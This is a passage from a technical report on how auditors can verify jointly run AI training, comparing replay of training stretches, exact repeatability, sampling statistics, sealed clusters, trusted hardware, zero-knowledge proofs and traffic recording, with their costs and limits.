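$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, H(d_a) \,\|\, r\big).$$

The texts are $d_1$ to $d_a$, and $r$ is a short number that the developer picks so that it can train on the same dataset more than once. Changing a single character in one text changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order of the texts. A forger trying to invent texts that push the model towards a chosen result would need to know the weights when each text comes up. But those weights depend on the order, which isn't settled until all the texts are fixed.

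In the worked example, each site could derive its data order from its own Merkle root, and the parties could derive version 0 from all three roots, so that no party could choose it alone. If C joined in round 501, it would need a new seed only for its own data. The defence doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows all the data in advance.

Choi and colleagues also judge the error relative to how far the weights moved. In terms of the weights $W_0$ at the start of the stretch, the test is

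$$\frac{\lVert W' - W \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert W' - W_0 \rVert + \lVert W - W_0 \rVert\right)} < \varepsilon.$$

Suppose site A's record shows a weight going from 1.00 to 0.90. If repeating the training gives 0.901, the recorded and repeated changes differ by about 1 per cent of their average, which could be rounding. If it gives 0.92, they differ by 22 per cent, and A probably did something that isn't in the record.

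The verifier repeats stretches of training with suspicious jumps in the weights, along with others chosen at random. The random ones are essential because a party that knows large changes will be checked could spread its undeclared training across many stretches, keeping each change small. Testing whether the model has memorised its recent data takes less computation than repeating the training, and can cover every stretch for about 1.3 per cent of the training computation. A later section describes these tests. Nguyen and colleagues similarly combine repeated segments with a score for whether the whole series of checkpoints looks like genuine training.

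Choi and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. In one stretch, they secretly added either 50 per cent more web text or computer code amounting to 5 per cent of the stretch. Repeating the stretch exposed both additions, but even the smaller one was about 25 million tokens. They concede that a modest addition in a few stretches could go unnoticed, and that their method doesn't detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

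Repeating part of the training proves little unless the record fixes what went into it. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced fine-tuning, tested this by removing one safeguard at a time. The trainer could swap in another base model unnoticed if the record didn't fix the base model's identity, use other data if each step wasn't linked to its committed batch, and forge the last checkpoint if the checkpoints weren't linked to each other. The site records described earlier contain all three safeguards.

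### Why the same training gives different results

A chip stores only a limited number of digits for each value and rounds after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the sum. Suppose it keeps three digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

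Training consists largely of very long sums, which chips split among many small processors. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that different types of chip split the sums differently, and that delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of addition. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives other causes of different results when training is repeated on different hardware. When multiplying and then adding, some hardware rounds once and some twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's normally keep them. Different makers' random-number generators also produce different numbers from the same seed.

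Software can remove the variation on a single type of chip much more easily than between types. *EigenAI* (2026), which covers running models, not training them, compared outputs bit for bit. The outputs of two separate H100 machines matched every time, while those of an H100 and an older A100 never did. Such differences can also affect a model's accuracy. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which changing the batch size, the number of chips or their generation shifted the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model by up to nine percentage points.

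At a single site, the auditor can rent the same type of chip or use the developer's. In a shared run, A might use NVIDIA chips, B AMD chips, and C a make that isn't sold in the other two countries. The auditor then needs access to all three types, or a way to repeat C's work on something else. Choi and colleagues recognise that a verifier may be unable to get specialised hardware, and suggest that the trainer repeat a stretch of training on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often, then do the same for part of that stretch, until what remains takes little enough computation for the verifier to repeat. The verifier would still need suitable chips for that last step.

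A wider tolerance would let the auditor use different chips, but it would give the party with the most unusual hardware the most room to hide undeclared training. It would also be hard to justify failing C for an error if an equally large one at A counted as a pass.

### Copying the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues get rid of the tolerance by making the auditor's chip round the same way as the trainer's. The trainer calculates each layer with 64-bit numbers and rounds the results to 32 bits. The two chips' 64-bit results differ only in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes the difference. Rounding fails to do so when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one chip may round up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded results near the halfway point, and the auditor copies those decisions.

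This gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip, for ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and for fine-tuning a GPT-2 model (117 million). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 rounding decisions per step. A dishonest trainer could in principle choose those decisions to its own advantage, but with so few of them it could hardly steer the model toward a particular result.

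The size of the log is the bigger problem. Even after compression, it took about 20 megabytes per GPT-2 step, and a step covered only 512 tokens. The log grows with the number of tokens, so C's 8 million tokens per step would produce more than 300 gigabytes each time, even if the model were as small as GPT-2. Over 500,000 steps, C's log alone would take about 156 petabytes, compared with 42 petabytes for full checkpoints every 50 steps at all three sites. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) also object in *Verde* that nothing guarantees the differences will stay within the extra digits.

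### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If the weights from a repeat must match exactly, the auditor and the site can compare hashes to find the first point where they disagree. Srivastava and colleagues find the disputed step by binary search, halving the stretch of training in question each time. Arun and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, narrow the dispute further to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication.

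Suppose an auditor repeats C's round 412 and gets a different result, and C insists that its record is right. Both repeat the 500 steps and submit a hash every 25 steps. A referee finds the first hash that differs, and the auditor and C repeat the 25 steps before it, this time with a hash at every step. This takes each of them 525 steps, or about 0.1 per cent of C's run. They then list the operations within the disputed step, with hashes of each one's inputs and outputs, and the referee looks for the first difference.

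1. If the operations themselves differ, one side used the wrong model or code, and the referee can compare it with the agreed specification.
2. If an input differs, the referee asks for proof that it was in the committed data or the starting checkpoint.
3. If only the output differs, the referee performs that one operation.

In the last case, the referee needs only about a hundredth of the computation of a whole step, so a court's expert or a small regulator could act as referee. The answer also helps explain the fault, since a different input suggests that C trained on other data, and a different output suggests that its arithmetic was wrong. A dishonest site may refuse to take part, so the contract should treat refusal as losing.

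The protocol was designed for a customer who gives the same job to two or more trainers, and it finds the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest. Duplicating the whole run would double the cost, so a consortium would probably use the protocol only when a spot check fails. If only the auditor repeated the work, the result depends on the auditor's honesty.

An honest site can also lose a dispute over its record. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues note in *OpGuard*, a method for debugging large training runs, that hardware glitches can silently corrupt the computation. If this happened to C, its own repeat would match the auditor's but not its record. C would have to admit that the record was wrong, but neither side could tell from the repeat whether a glitch or undeclared training had caused the mismatch.

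### What exact repeatability costs

Disputes can be resolved only if honestly run machines produce identical results. Arun and colleagues' software library, RepOps, achieves this by adding numbers in one fixed order on all supported hardware. With RepOps, training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 67 per cent longer on an A100 and 374 per cent longer on a smaller T4. This version worked only with 32-bit numbers and on one chip at a time.

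A year later, Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, used RepOps to train Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 chips. They published the data, a hash of every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on a single NVIDIA or Apple graphics chip, or on an ordinary processor, and should get the same bits. The team claims that the final hash proves that the model was trained exactly as declared. But the hashes prove nothing about a step until somebody repeats it, and the team expects many volunteers to share this work.

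Training with the repeatable software was about five to seven times slower than with ordinary software. The team used 8-bit numbers to limit the slowdown, and after 400 billion tokens the loss was about 0.2 higher than in a comparable 16-bit run. With 16-bit numbers, the repeatable software was 12 times slower than ordinary software on a single machine.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the sums exact, so that their order doesn't have to be fixed. The method applies to training with 4-bit numbers. Chips can usually add the products of such short numbers without rounding, and the software recalculates any results for which it can't confirm this. In a test of 200 steps with an 8-billion-parameter model, AMD and NVIDIA chips produced identical weights and optimizer states. On AMD chips, with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, each step was 11.8 to 60.5 per cent slower than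 in ordinary 4-bit training for larger inputs, and up to 77.3 per cent slower for smaller ones. With larger inputs, the method was still faster than 16-bit training, so a consortium that would otherwise have used 16 bits might not lose any time. A 200-step test can't show whether the final model would be as good as one trained with 16 bits.

| Work | Tested on | Identical results on | Extra training time |
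|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 23 and 117 million parameters | Three types of NVIDIA chip | 20–40% |
| Arun and colleagues | Llama, 1 billion | Different NVIDIA chips, one at a time | 67–374% |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | NVIDIA and Apple chips, ordinary processors | 420–580% |
| *ReplayAudit* | Fine-tuning, 7–14 billion | Repeats of the same run | 9–13% |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 8–14 billion | AMD and NVIDIA chips | 12–61% with larger inputs |

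The overhead can be lower if repeats always run on the same hardware. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2 per cent for NVIDIA's Megatron Core software, though it gives the same result only with the same chips in the same arrangement. Some individual operations can slow down more when made repeatable. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues report that a repeatable version of the backward pass of attention, a common operation, can run up to 37.9 per cent slower than the ordinary version.

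Making the run repeatable may cost more than repeating parts of it, because the parties pay the extra cost on every step, whether or not anyone checks that step. In the worked example, which costs about \$17 million to run, an extra 12 to 61 per cent would add \$2 million to \$10 million, and Open-1B's slowdown would add more than \$70 million.

Some developers accept part of this overhead anyway. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, DeepSeek-V4's training software is repeatable from end to end, and OpGuard compares runs bit for bit to find faults. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated proofs of training as needing research and development. The newer systems have reduced the work that remains, but the overhead figures above only cover models of up to 14 billion parameters, and none comes from separate companies training together.

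If a repeated stretch of training matches the original exactly, nothing outside the record affected its result. Chan and colleagues wanted to show this when they proposed proof-of-learning to check that a developer had used only an agreed dataset. Exact repeatability also reduces storage, because C could keep one checkpoint per round and only a hash every 50 steps, and regenerate the checkpoints in between if the auditor asked for them.

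### Recomputing every merge

Merges are much easier to reproduce exactly. The coordinator can add the three updates in a fixed order on an ordinary processor, and does so only once every 500 steps. In Open-1B, the machines had to exchange results in a fixed order at every training step. This took 1.13 times as long as an ordinary exchange with two machines, and 3.54 times as long with six. Even the six-machine slowdown would add little to the training time if the exchange happened only once a round.

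An auditor can therefore recompute all 1,000 merges. It starts from version 0 with no momentum, applies the first three updates and compares the result with the recorded hash of version 1. It repeats this for each version up to version 1,000. The auditor needs all 3,000 updates, which take up 600 terabytes and cost about \$12,000 a month to store at \$20 per terabyte. It doesn't need the intermediate versions because it produces them along the way. A machine that reads 5 gigabytes per second would need about a day and a half.

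Each weight goes through these merges independently of the others. If the record includes Merkle trees of the updates and versions, a party without much equipment could therefore follow one weight in a million through the whole run using only 600 megabytes of updates. This wouldn't work for a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo's, which averages the lengths and directions of whole blocks of weights.

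A mismatch can show what is missing from the record. In the earlier example with a single weight, the three updates should move it from 1.00 to 0.942. If the recorded version has 0.940, the weight fell by 0.002 more than the average of the three updates explains. The cause might be a fourth site, a wrong merge weight or a change the coordinator made by hand.

Every party can do all of this if it is allowed to see the other parties' updates, but some may refuse to share theirs because updates can reveal something about the data. The check establishes that the recorded updates produced the final model, but not where those updates came from. C could send 100 billion invented numbers in every round, and all 1,000 merges would still be correct.

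### How many rounds to repeat

The run has 3,000 site-rounds, each consisting of one site's local steps between two merges. Let $N$ be this total, $F$ the number with false records and $n$ the number the auditor repeats. If the auditor draws them at random, and a repeat always exposes a false record, the probability of finding at least one is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-F}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n} \;\approx\; 1 - \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{F}.$$

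If 1 per cent of the rounds are false, then $F = 30$, and about 285 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false round. These checks repeat 9.5 per cent of the run, which costs about \$1.6 million in computation.

With checkpoints every 50 steps, the auditor can draw from 30,000 shorter stretches. If the same 30 rounds are false throughout, 300 stretches are false, and 297 checks are enough. This reduces the repeated computation to about 1 per cent of the run, but the extra checkpoints need more storage. The reduction in computation disappears if a party falsifies only one stretch in each of those 30 rounds.

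| What is false | What the auditor repeats | Checks for 95% | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 rounds throughout | Whole rounds | 285 | 9.5% |
| 30 rounds throughout | 50-step stretches | 297 | 1.0% |
| One stretch in each of 30 rounds | 50-step stretches | 2,850 | 9.5% |
| One round | Whole rounds | 2,850 | 95% |

The probability of finding a single false round is the share of rounds the auditor checks, so 285 checks have only a 9.5 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling therefore works well against a party that wants to save money by training less than it claims, because it has to cheat in many rounds to save much, but badly against a party that wants to plant something in the model. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few examples can be enough for a backdoor, and these would fit into one round. A contract could still deter this if the penalty were more than about ten times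 what the party stood to gain and somebody could collect it.

An auditor who wants the same assurance about each party needs a larger sample. If 10 of C's 1,000 rounds are false, the auditor needs to check 258 of C's rounds for a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. Doing this for all three sites means checking 774 rounds, or 26 per cent of the run. If each check covers a 50-step stretch instead of a whole round, the total is 882 checks, or about 3 per cent of the run. For a single developer, the smaller overall sample would be enough, because one company is responsible for every round.

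A tolerance makes large samples risky for honest parties. If an honest round has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the tolerance, 285 checks have a 94 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Reducing that to 5 per cent would require a chance of about 1 in 5,600 per check, and therefore a wider tolerance, which would leave more room for cheating. With exact repeatability, only faults such as hardware glitches would cause false alarms.

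### A separate sample for waiting steps

In the worked example, C takes seven steps at the start of each round while its previous update and the new shared version are in transit. Only one 50-step stretch in ten contains such a wait, so a sample of 297 stretches would include about 30 of the run's 2,997 waits. If 1 per cent of the waits had false records, the auditor would have only a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one.

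The ordinary sample could also miss the most important moment, when C replaces its weights with the version that has just arrived or blends the two. A repeat doesn't test the checkpoint it starts from. If C saved its first checkpoint of the round just after version 411 arrived, a repeat from there would show that C trained correctly from those weights, but not how it got them. To check a wait, the auditor therefore has to repeat the training from when C sends its update until just after C has loaded the new version, feeding in version 411 at the recorded step. The auditor then compares both the weights and the optimizer state with C's record, because where the new version overwrote the weights from earlier steps, the optimizer state may be the only remaining trace of the data used in them.

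Waits are short, so repeating 285 of them takes only 1,995 local steps, about 0.13 per cent of the run. If 1 per cent of waits are false, this has a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. Repeating all 2,997 takes 1.4 per cent of the run and would find even a single false wait. This may be worth doing if the parties are worried about hidden data, since no practical sample of ordinary steps offers the same assurance about those steps.

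The record must also include the state after each wait. A hash of the state is enough if training is exactly repeatable. If the auditor instead accepts results within a tolerance, C has to keep the actual weights and optimizer state. This adds 1.2 terabytes per wait, unless the random draw takes place soon enough for C to delete most of the saved states.

How the auditor draws this sample depends on the merging method. With eager updates, every step after the first round is a waiting step, so the ordinary sample already covers them. The auditor only has to make sure that some stretches include the end of a round, where the site performs its own merge. With 24 fragments, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, any 50-step stretch contains dozens of merges. The auditor then needs the fragments that arrived during the stretch and the exact step at which each arrived. If C recorded one arrival a step too late,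 an exact repeat would fail even though C had trained honestly.

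## Checking the record without exposing data and weights

A party may be unwilling or legally unable to give an auditor the data, checkpoints and settings needed to repeat its training. A hospital group in the consortium, for example, could hardly send patient records to an auditor abroad, but it still has to account for how it used them. George and colleagues point out that European data-protection law requires institutions both to demonstrate compliance and to share as little personal data as possible.

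A single developer only has to protect its data and weights from the auditor, while parties that train a model together may also want to keep some information from each other. In the worked example, A, B and C all receive every shared version of the model, so they have few weights to hide from each other. But C may want to hide its texts and local settings from A and B as well as from the auditor, and all three will probably want to hide the weights from whichever government the auditor answers to.

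### Sealed clusters

Shavit's arrangement, described earlier, needs a cluster that both sides trust to repeat parts of the training, but it isn't obvious who could build one. Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a design for agreements between rival states that tries to avoid the need for a cluster both sides trust. It puts a sealed cluster inside the inspected party's own data centre, so confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

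The cluster contains at least three separate computers from different supply chains. The inspected party trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a different one.

1. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to check, over a link that physically carries light in only one direction.
2. The inspected party supplies the matching files. Optical splitters, which are little more than fused glass fibres, copy every input to all three computers.
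3. Each computer compares the files with the hashes, repeats the computation and reaches a verdict.
4. If the verdicts agree, the result leaves the cluster. The inspected party's equipment re-sends the signal with altered timing, so that nobody can hide a message in it, and the verifier's computer confirms that the content is unchanged.

Each side therefore relies on its own computer. The verifier's computer would detect a false pass, and the inspected party's would detect an attempt to send out anything beyond the verdict. Both sides still have to trust the people guarding the room, as well as the splitters and one-way links, which they can examine under a microscope. A rigged computer could also leak one bit by causing a disagreement, so both sides agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate.

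This suits a shared run quite well, because C's work between two merges depends only on files C already has. A sealed cluster at C's site could repeat C's rounds without any data from A or B. For the earlier sample of 294 fifty-step stretches per site, each of the three computers would need about 50,000 chip-hours at C, or roughly a month with 64 chips. At \$2 per chip-hour, checking C would cost about \$300,000, and checking all three sites about \$1.5 million.

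The three computers must get identical results on different hardware, so exact repeatability is a problem here too. Cankaya suggests software that imitates the original chip's order of addition, and has demonstrated it for running a 4-billion-parameter model but not for training one. Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya published the draft partly to find its flaws, and warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. A shared run would need a sealed cluster in each country, and each cluster is another place where information could leak. A later section discusses who might run these clusters.

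### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs a program in isolation, even from the machine's operating system. The chip can issue an attestation, a signed statement containing a hash of that program. If C trained inside such an environment, it could send the auditor an attestation along with hashes of its data, starting weights and result. The auditor would then know that a genuine chip had run the agreed program on the committed files, but not whether those files were the texts C had described.

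An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip and its supply chain. Companies that buy from the same supplier may accept that, but rival states probably won't. Cankaya mentions researchers who hid a malicious change in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuitry, and advises against trying to build advanced chips that two rival states could both trust. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think features built into chips could offer the clearest view of what the chips do, but list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. If A, B and C use chips from three makers, the auditor has to trust all three, including one that C's government may be able to pressure.

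Hardware support is also patchy. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026), only the newest platforms, such as NVIDIA's B200, offer full protection across the main processor and the AI chips. The H100 and H200 must pass data through encrypted buffers, which slows training considerably, and older chips such as the A100 have no such protection.

One design combines a protected processor with unprotected AI chips. The AI chips compute the gradients, and the processor keeps the weights and optimizer state, updates the model and recomputes a random sample of the gradients. On language-model tasks, this added 4.4 to 14.9 per cent to the training time, while running everything on the protected processor was eight to nine times slower than ordinary training.

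These figures are for differentially private training, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise to every update. Because of those limits, a trainer who falsified fewer than 50 steps gained little in the attacks that Ge and colleagues tried. Ordinary training has no such limits, so a few unchecked steps could do more damage.

Their treatment of rounding differences might help with ordinary training too. A dishonest chip could push the model slightly in the same direction at many steps while staying within the tolerance each time. The protected processor therefore also caps the running total of the differences it finds. An auditor who accepts a tolerance when repeating C's rounds could do the same.

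In a shared run, trusted hardware may be most practical for the merge, which needs no AI chips. If the coordinator merged the parties' updates inside a protected processor, each party could confirm that the coordinator had followed the agreed rule without seeing the others' updates.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. C could use one to prove that it has a batch from the dataset with Merkle root $R$, and that one training step on that batch turns weights with hash $X$ into weights with hash $Y$. The auditor sees $R$, $X$, $Y$ and the proof, but neither the batch nor the weights.

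To produce the proof, software turns the computation into a large set of equations, called constraints, that hold only if every operation was correct. It then proves that C knows values that satisfy all of them. Checking a proof can take milliseconds on a laptop. The auditor has to trust the mathematics and a public checking program, but not a chip maker or a sealed room.

Making the proof is much harder. Proof systems use exact arithmetic, whereas AI chips round their results. Most earlier systems converted the model to whole numbers first, so they proved a slightly different computation from the one that took place. They were also slow. According to Cankaya, zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model, with no training involved. Ge and colleagues say that proving private training can take more than 1,000 times as long as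 the training, even for a model with 10 million parameters.

### The June 2026 proposal

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes getting around these problems with constraints that reproduce the chip's own rounding and proofs that cover random samples of the run. Before training, the developer commits to its dataset, starting weights and a specification of one training step. The specification stays private, so the auditor doesn't learn the model's design. During training, the developer publishes Merkle roots of six intermediate results from every layer at every step.

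The opening proof shows that the machines ran the committed procedure for one training step, but it doesn't cover the remaining steps. Once the developer has made these commitments, the auditor picks random entries from the dataset. The developer makes a batch from these entries, performs one complete training step from the starting weights, and proves that the entries belong to the dataset and that the step followed the specification. The resulting weights become the first link in the published chain.

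Sampled step proofs cover those. After the hashes for a stretch are final, the auditor picks a step, one of its large tables of numbers (such as the result of a matrix multiplication), and $k$ random entries in that table. The developer loads the stored weights, repeats the work on its own chips and supplies the numbers needed for the proof. The proof program checks them against the published roots and recalculates only the chosen entries. If a fraction $f$ of the table is wrong, the probability of missing the error is

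$$P_{\text{miss}} = (1-f)^k.$$

Checking the recommended 4,605 entries misses an error in 1 per cent of the table with a probability of about $10^{-20}$. But it misses an error in 0.1 per cent of the table about once in 100 tries, and 95 per cent of the time if the error affects only one entry in 100,000. To catch an error, the auditor also has to pick the table and step that contain it. However, the proof links neighbouring results, because each layer's output must match the next layer's input, and the new weights must follow from the old ones and the gradient.

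The third part is a limit that the developer announces before training. Each step proof carries a running total of the computation used:

$$F(t) = F(t-1) + F_{\text{step}}, \qquad F(t) \le F_{\max}.$$

A developer could, for example, commit to keeping its training compute below the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the total exceeded that threshold, the developer could no longer produce a valid proof.

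The total includes only declared work, so the auditor also has to look for undeclared work. If a matrix is wider than declared, its Merkle tree has the wrong shape. If the developer trained on $\alpha$ times as much data as it committed to, $Q$ random checks of the inputs would expose this with probability $1-\alpha^{-Q}$. Seven checks are enough for 99 per cent confidence if the developer used twice as much data as it committed to, and 49 if it used 10 per cent more. Extra training steps would show up as extra exchanges between machines, but only if an independent party recorded the traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that testing a claim about computation alone would cost \$15,000 to \$25,000, compared with \$7 million to \$14 million for a thorough random check of the whole procedure.

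### Cost, maturity and the critics

For a \$100 million run with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's overhead would be 2 to 10 per cent. Most of this comes from making the training exactly repeatable, which added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent when they measured it on a much smaller Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The remaining figures are estimates. The measurements leave out a common way of dividing the work within one machine. For that method, the repeatable settings they tested lose 64 to 89 per cent of the communication bandwidth, which they hope to avoid with new software.

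The proofs would cost about \$326,000 for a suggested mix of about 10,600 checks, only ten of which cover a whole training step. Proving one whole step would cost about \$14,000 and occupy 1,024 chips for seven hours. In a \$100 million run of 100,000 steps, each step costs \$1,000 on average, so proving a step costs about 14 times as much as running it, and the total stays small only because very few steps are proved in full.

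The developer must also be able to recover the weights from any step the auditor picks. At two bytes per weight, storing the weights from the last 100 steps of the worked example would take 20 terabytes at each site. Storing them for all 500,000 steps would take 100 petabytes, so for older steps the parties would have to repeat training from saved checkpoints.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips, but a large part of it doesn't exist yet. They say nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the backward calculation that yields the gradients, for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips actually use. Their first target is a model with only a million parameters. They call this their riskiest milestone and say a fundamental obstacle would force them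 to redesign the protocol. The proposal also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

In 2023, Shavit thought such proofs were too inefficient for long training runs with billions of parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that the proofs would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000 and reveal the model's design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this as a description of earlier systems but attribute the extra computation to a particular way of building proofs. They argue that checking samples without repeating the computation inside the proof would reduce the computation needed by about five orders of magnitude, and that the private specification would hide the design.

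This is a good answer to the figure of 500,000, but the proofs that need less computation also establish less. They offer much the same kind of statistical assurance as repeating a random sample, with the important advantage that nobody sees the data. Nobody has yet proved backpropagation for a language model, so the estimated overhead is for a system that may not work. Cankaya's main plan is sealed clusters, with zero-knowledge proofs as the fallback. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that parties could probably get around any of the hardware-based methods until research and infrastructure had advanced substantially.

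### Recording traffic between machines

Independent recording makes it harder to invent consistent hashes for training that never happened. In these proposals, a network tap copies the data passing through a cable, hashes the copy, and gives the auditor only the hashes. If C later reveals an intermediate result, the auditor can check that the same numbers crossed the cable at the recorded step.

In the stronger version of the June 2026 proposal, the auditor owns the tap, so C can't control what the tap records. The weaker version uses a programmable network card in C's own machines and relies on the card's attestation. C will worry that the auditor's tap could leak secrets. In Cankaya's design, C receives an exact copy of everything the tap sends out and recalculates the hashes itself. The tap sends no timestamps, because somebody could hide information in their last digits.

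Ordinary taps are common, and the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse has used 60 devices to record its trading network in Frankfurt. Training is harder to record than a model's conversations with its users, because the chips exchange so much data that a tap would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, using hardware that both sides can inspect. It's also hard to match the recorded bytes with the numbers in C's training record, since NVIDIA's standard communication software has no fixed public format for the data it sends. A tap on a cable between machines also can't record what the chips inside one machine send each other.

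| Method | What a pass shows | Whom to trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed cluster | Sampled stretches give the recorded results | One's own computer, the optical parts and the guards | About three times an ordinary repeat | Design only |
| Trusted hardware | A genuine chip ran the stated program on the committed files | The chip maker and its suppliers | 4–15% in one test of private training | On sale, but full support only on the newest chips |
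| Zero-knowledge proof | Sampled operations follow from the committed data and weights | The mathematics and the checking program | Estimated at 2–10% | About three years from a proof of concept |
| Traffic recording | The hashed data crossed a particular cable | Whoever made and guards the tap | No reliable figure for training | Ordinary taps exist, secure ones for training don't |

### What changes when several parties train together

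Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list training across several sites as an open problem. Their protocol assumes that the auditor can observe every link between machines, but in a shared run different organisations control different links. The auditor would need permission from A, B and C, and perhaps from the telecom companies that connect them.

The links between sites are much easier to record than those inside a cluster. In the worked example, C sends a 200-gigabyte update only once per round, so a modest tap would be enough to show which version C received and which update it sent. The tap would have to be installed on C's premises, at a point before C encrypts the update. It also couldn't count local steps. If B made 600 steps in a round and reported 500, the outside link would still carry one update. A tap inside B's cluster could detect the extra 100 steps, because the machines there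 exchange data at every step.

Merging also interrupts the chain of proofs. The June 2026 proposal requires each new set of weights to follow from the previous set and the gradient, but C's weights don't when it loads version 411. The checking program rejects any operation that the specification doesn't describe, so the specification would have to include the merge and the treatment of waiting steps. The running limit would also have to cover the sites' combined total, since three sites that each stay below $10^{25}$ FLOP can exceed it together. The parties could divide the limit between them in advance, or the coordinator could add up their proven totals at each merge.

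Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues name four sub-problems but don't solve them. The first is keeping the commitments of several recorders consistent. C's tap and the coordinator's tap should produce matching hashes for the same update, but they won't if they split the data differently or if only one records it after compression. The parties therefore need a common format, which in the worked example would cover about 6,000 transfers (3,000 updates and 3,000 deliveries of a shared version).

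Clocks and delays can also cause errors. Suppose the recorders use local time and C's clock is 20 seconds ahead of the coordinator's. That hardly matters in a round of 2 hours and 24 minutes, but a local step lasts only 17 seconds, so an arrival could be assigned to the wrong waiting step. The vector clocks described earlier would avoid this because they rely on step numbers.

The third is combining hashes from sites that may be dishonest. All three parties receive version 411, so if C reports a different hash for it, A and B can contradict C. They can't do this for C's local training, because only C has those files. Two parties could also conspire to outvote the third. Silent hardware errors can also look the same as undeclared training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which would mean about 80 to 840 errors in the worked example's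 8.4 million chip-hours.

The last sub-problem is incentives. C would have to slow down its chips to make its work checkable, but every party would benefit. If merges wait for all sites, A and B would lose time too. They might prefer not to find a fault at C, since a fault could make the model they paid for unsellable. A contract could share the cost of proofs and protect a party that reports a fault.

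### Proofs from federated learning

Federated learning researchers have worked on mutual distrust for longer, though with much smaller models. In PoCoFL, a framework George and colleagues published in October 2026, each participant proves only that its update meets conditions the group chose beforehand, rather than proving all of its local training. One condition is that the updated model performs well enough on the participant's committed data. The same proof confirms the size of that dataset, which determines how much the update counts. An auditor can recheck the proofs later without seeing the data.

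A consortium could use this to stop a party from gaining influence with a false token count, as C could under Google's weighting rule. But the proof would tie the count only to C's committed data, which may not be what C trained on. George and colleagues also assume that dishonest participants don't conspire with the server, which may be too optimistic if the parties set up the coordinator.

The tests of the proofs used five participants over five rounds on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each zero-knowledge proof covered only two to four images. A participant took 80 to 640 seconds to make a proof, depending on the condition, and checking it took under four seconds. In separate runs without proofs, a fifth of the 100 participants submitted a sabotaged model in two of the 100 rounds. Final accuracy was 49.4 per cent when the server enforced the condition and 33.1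 per cent when it didn't. The tests show that such conditions can be useful, but at a far smaller scale than an update with 100 billion numbers.

Secure multi-party computation lets parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs, so it could help with questions that involve several parties' data. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, use it for audits after training, with cryptographic receipts that tie the audit to the original data and model. A and B could in principle use such an audit to find out how many documents they had both trained on, which their commitments can't reveal. Lycklama and colleagues note that these computations scale very badly with the number of parties. They would therefore suit a consortium of three far better than an open network of 70.

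## What the updates and the finished model reveal

Sometimes nobody can repeat a site's work because the site has deleted its checkpoints, refuses access or has left the consortium. An auditor then has only the updates that the site sent and the shared versions of the model. This is still more to examine than a single developer's run would leave, which is the finished weights and perhaps a few saved checkpoints. The worked example has 3,000 updates, each from a known site and round.

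### Scoring updates in an open network

Covenant-72B's organisers couldn't inspect contributors' machines, so they had to judge contributors by their updates. They used a validation system called Gauntlet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

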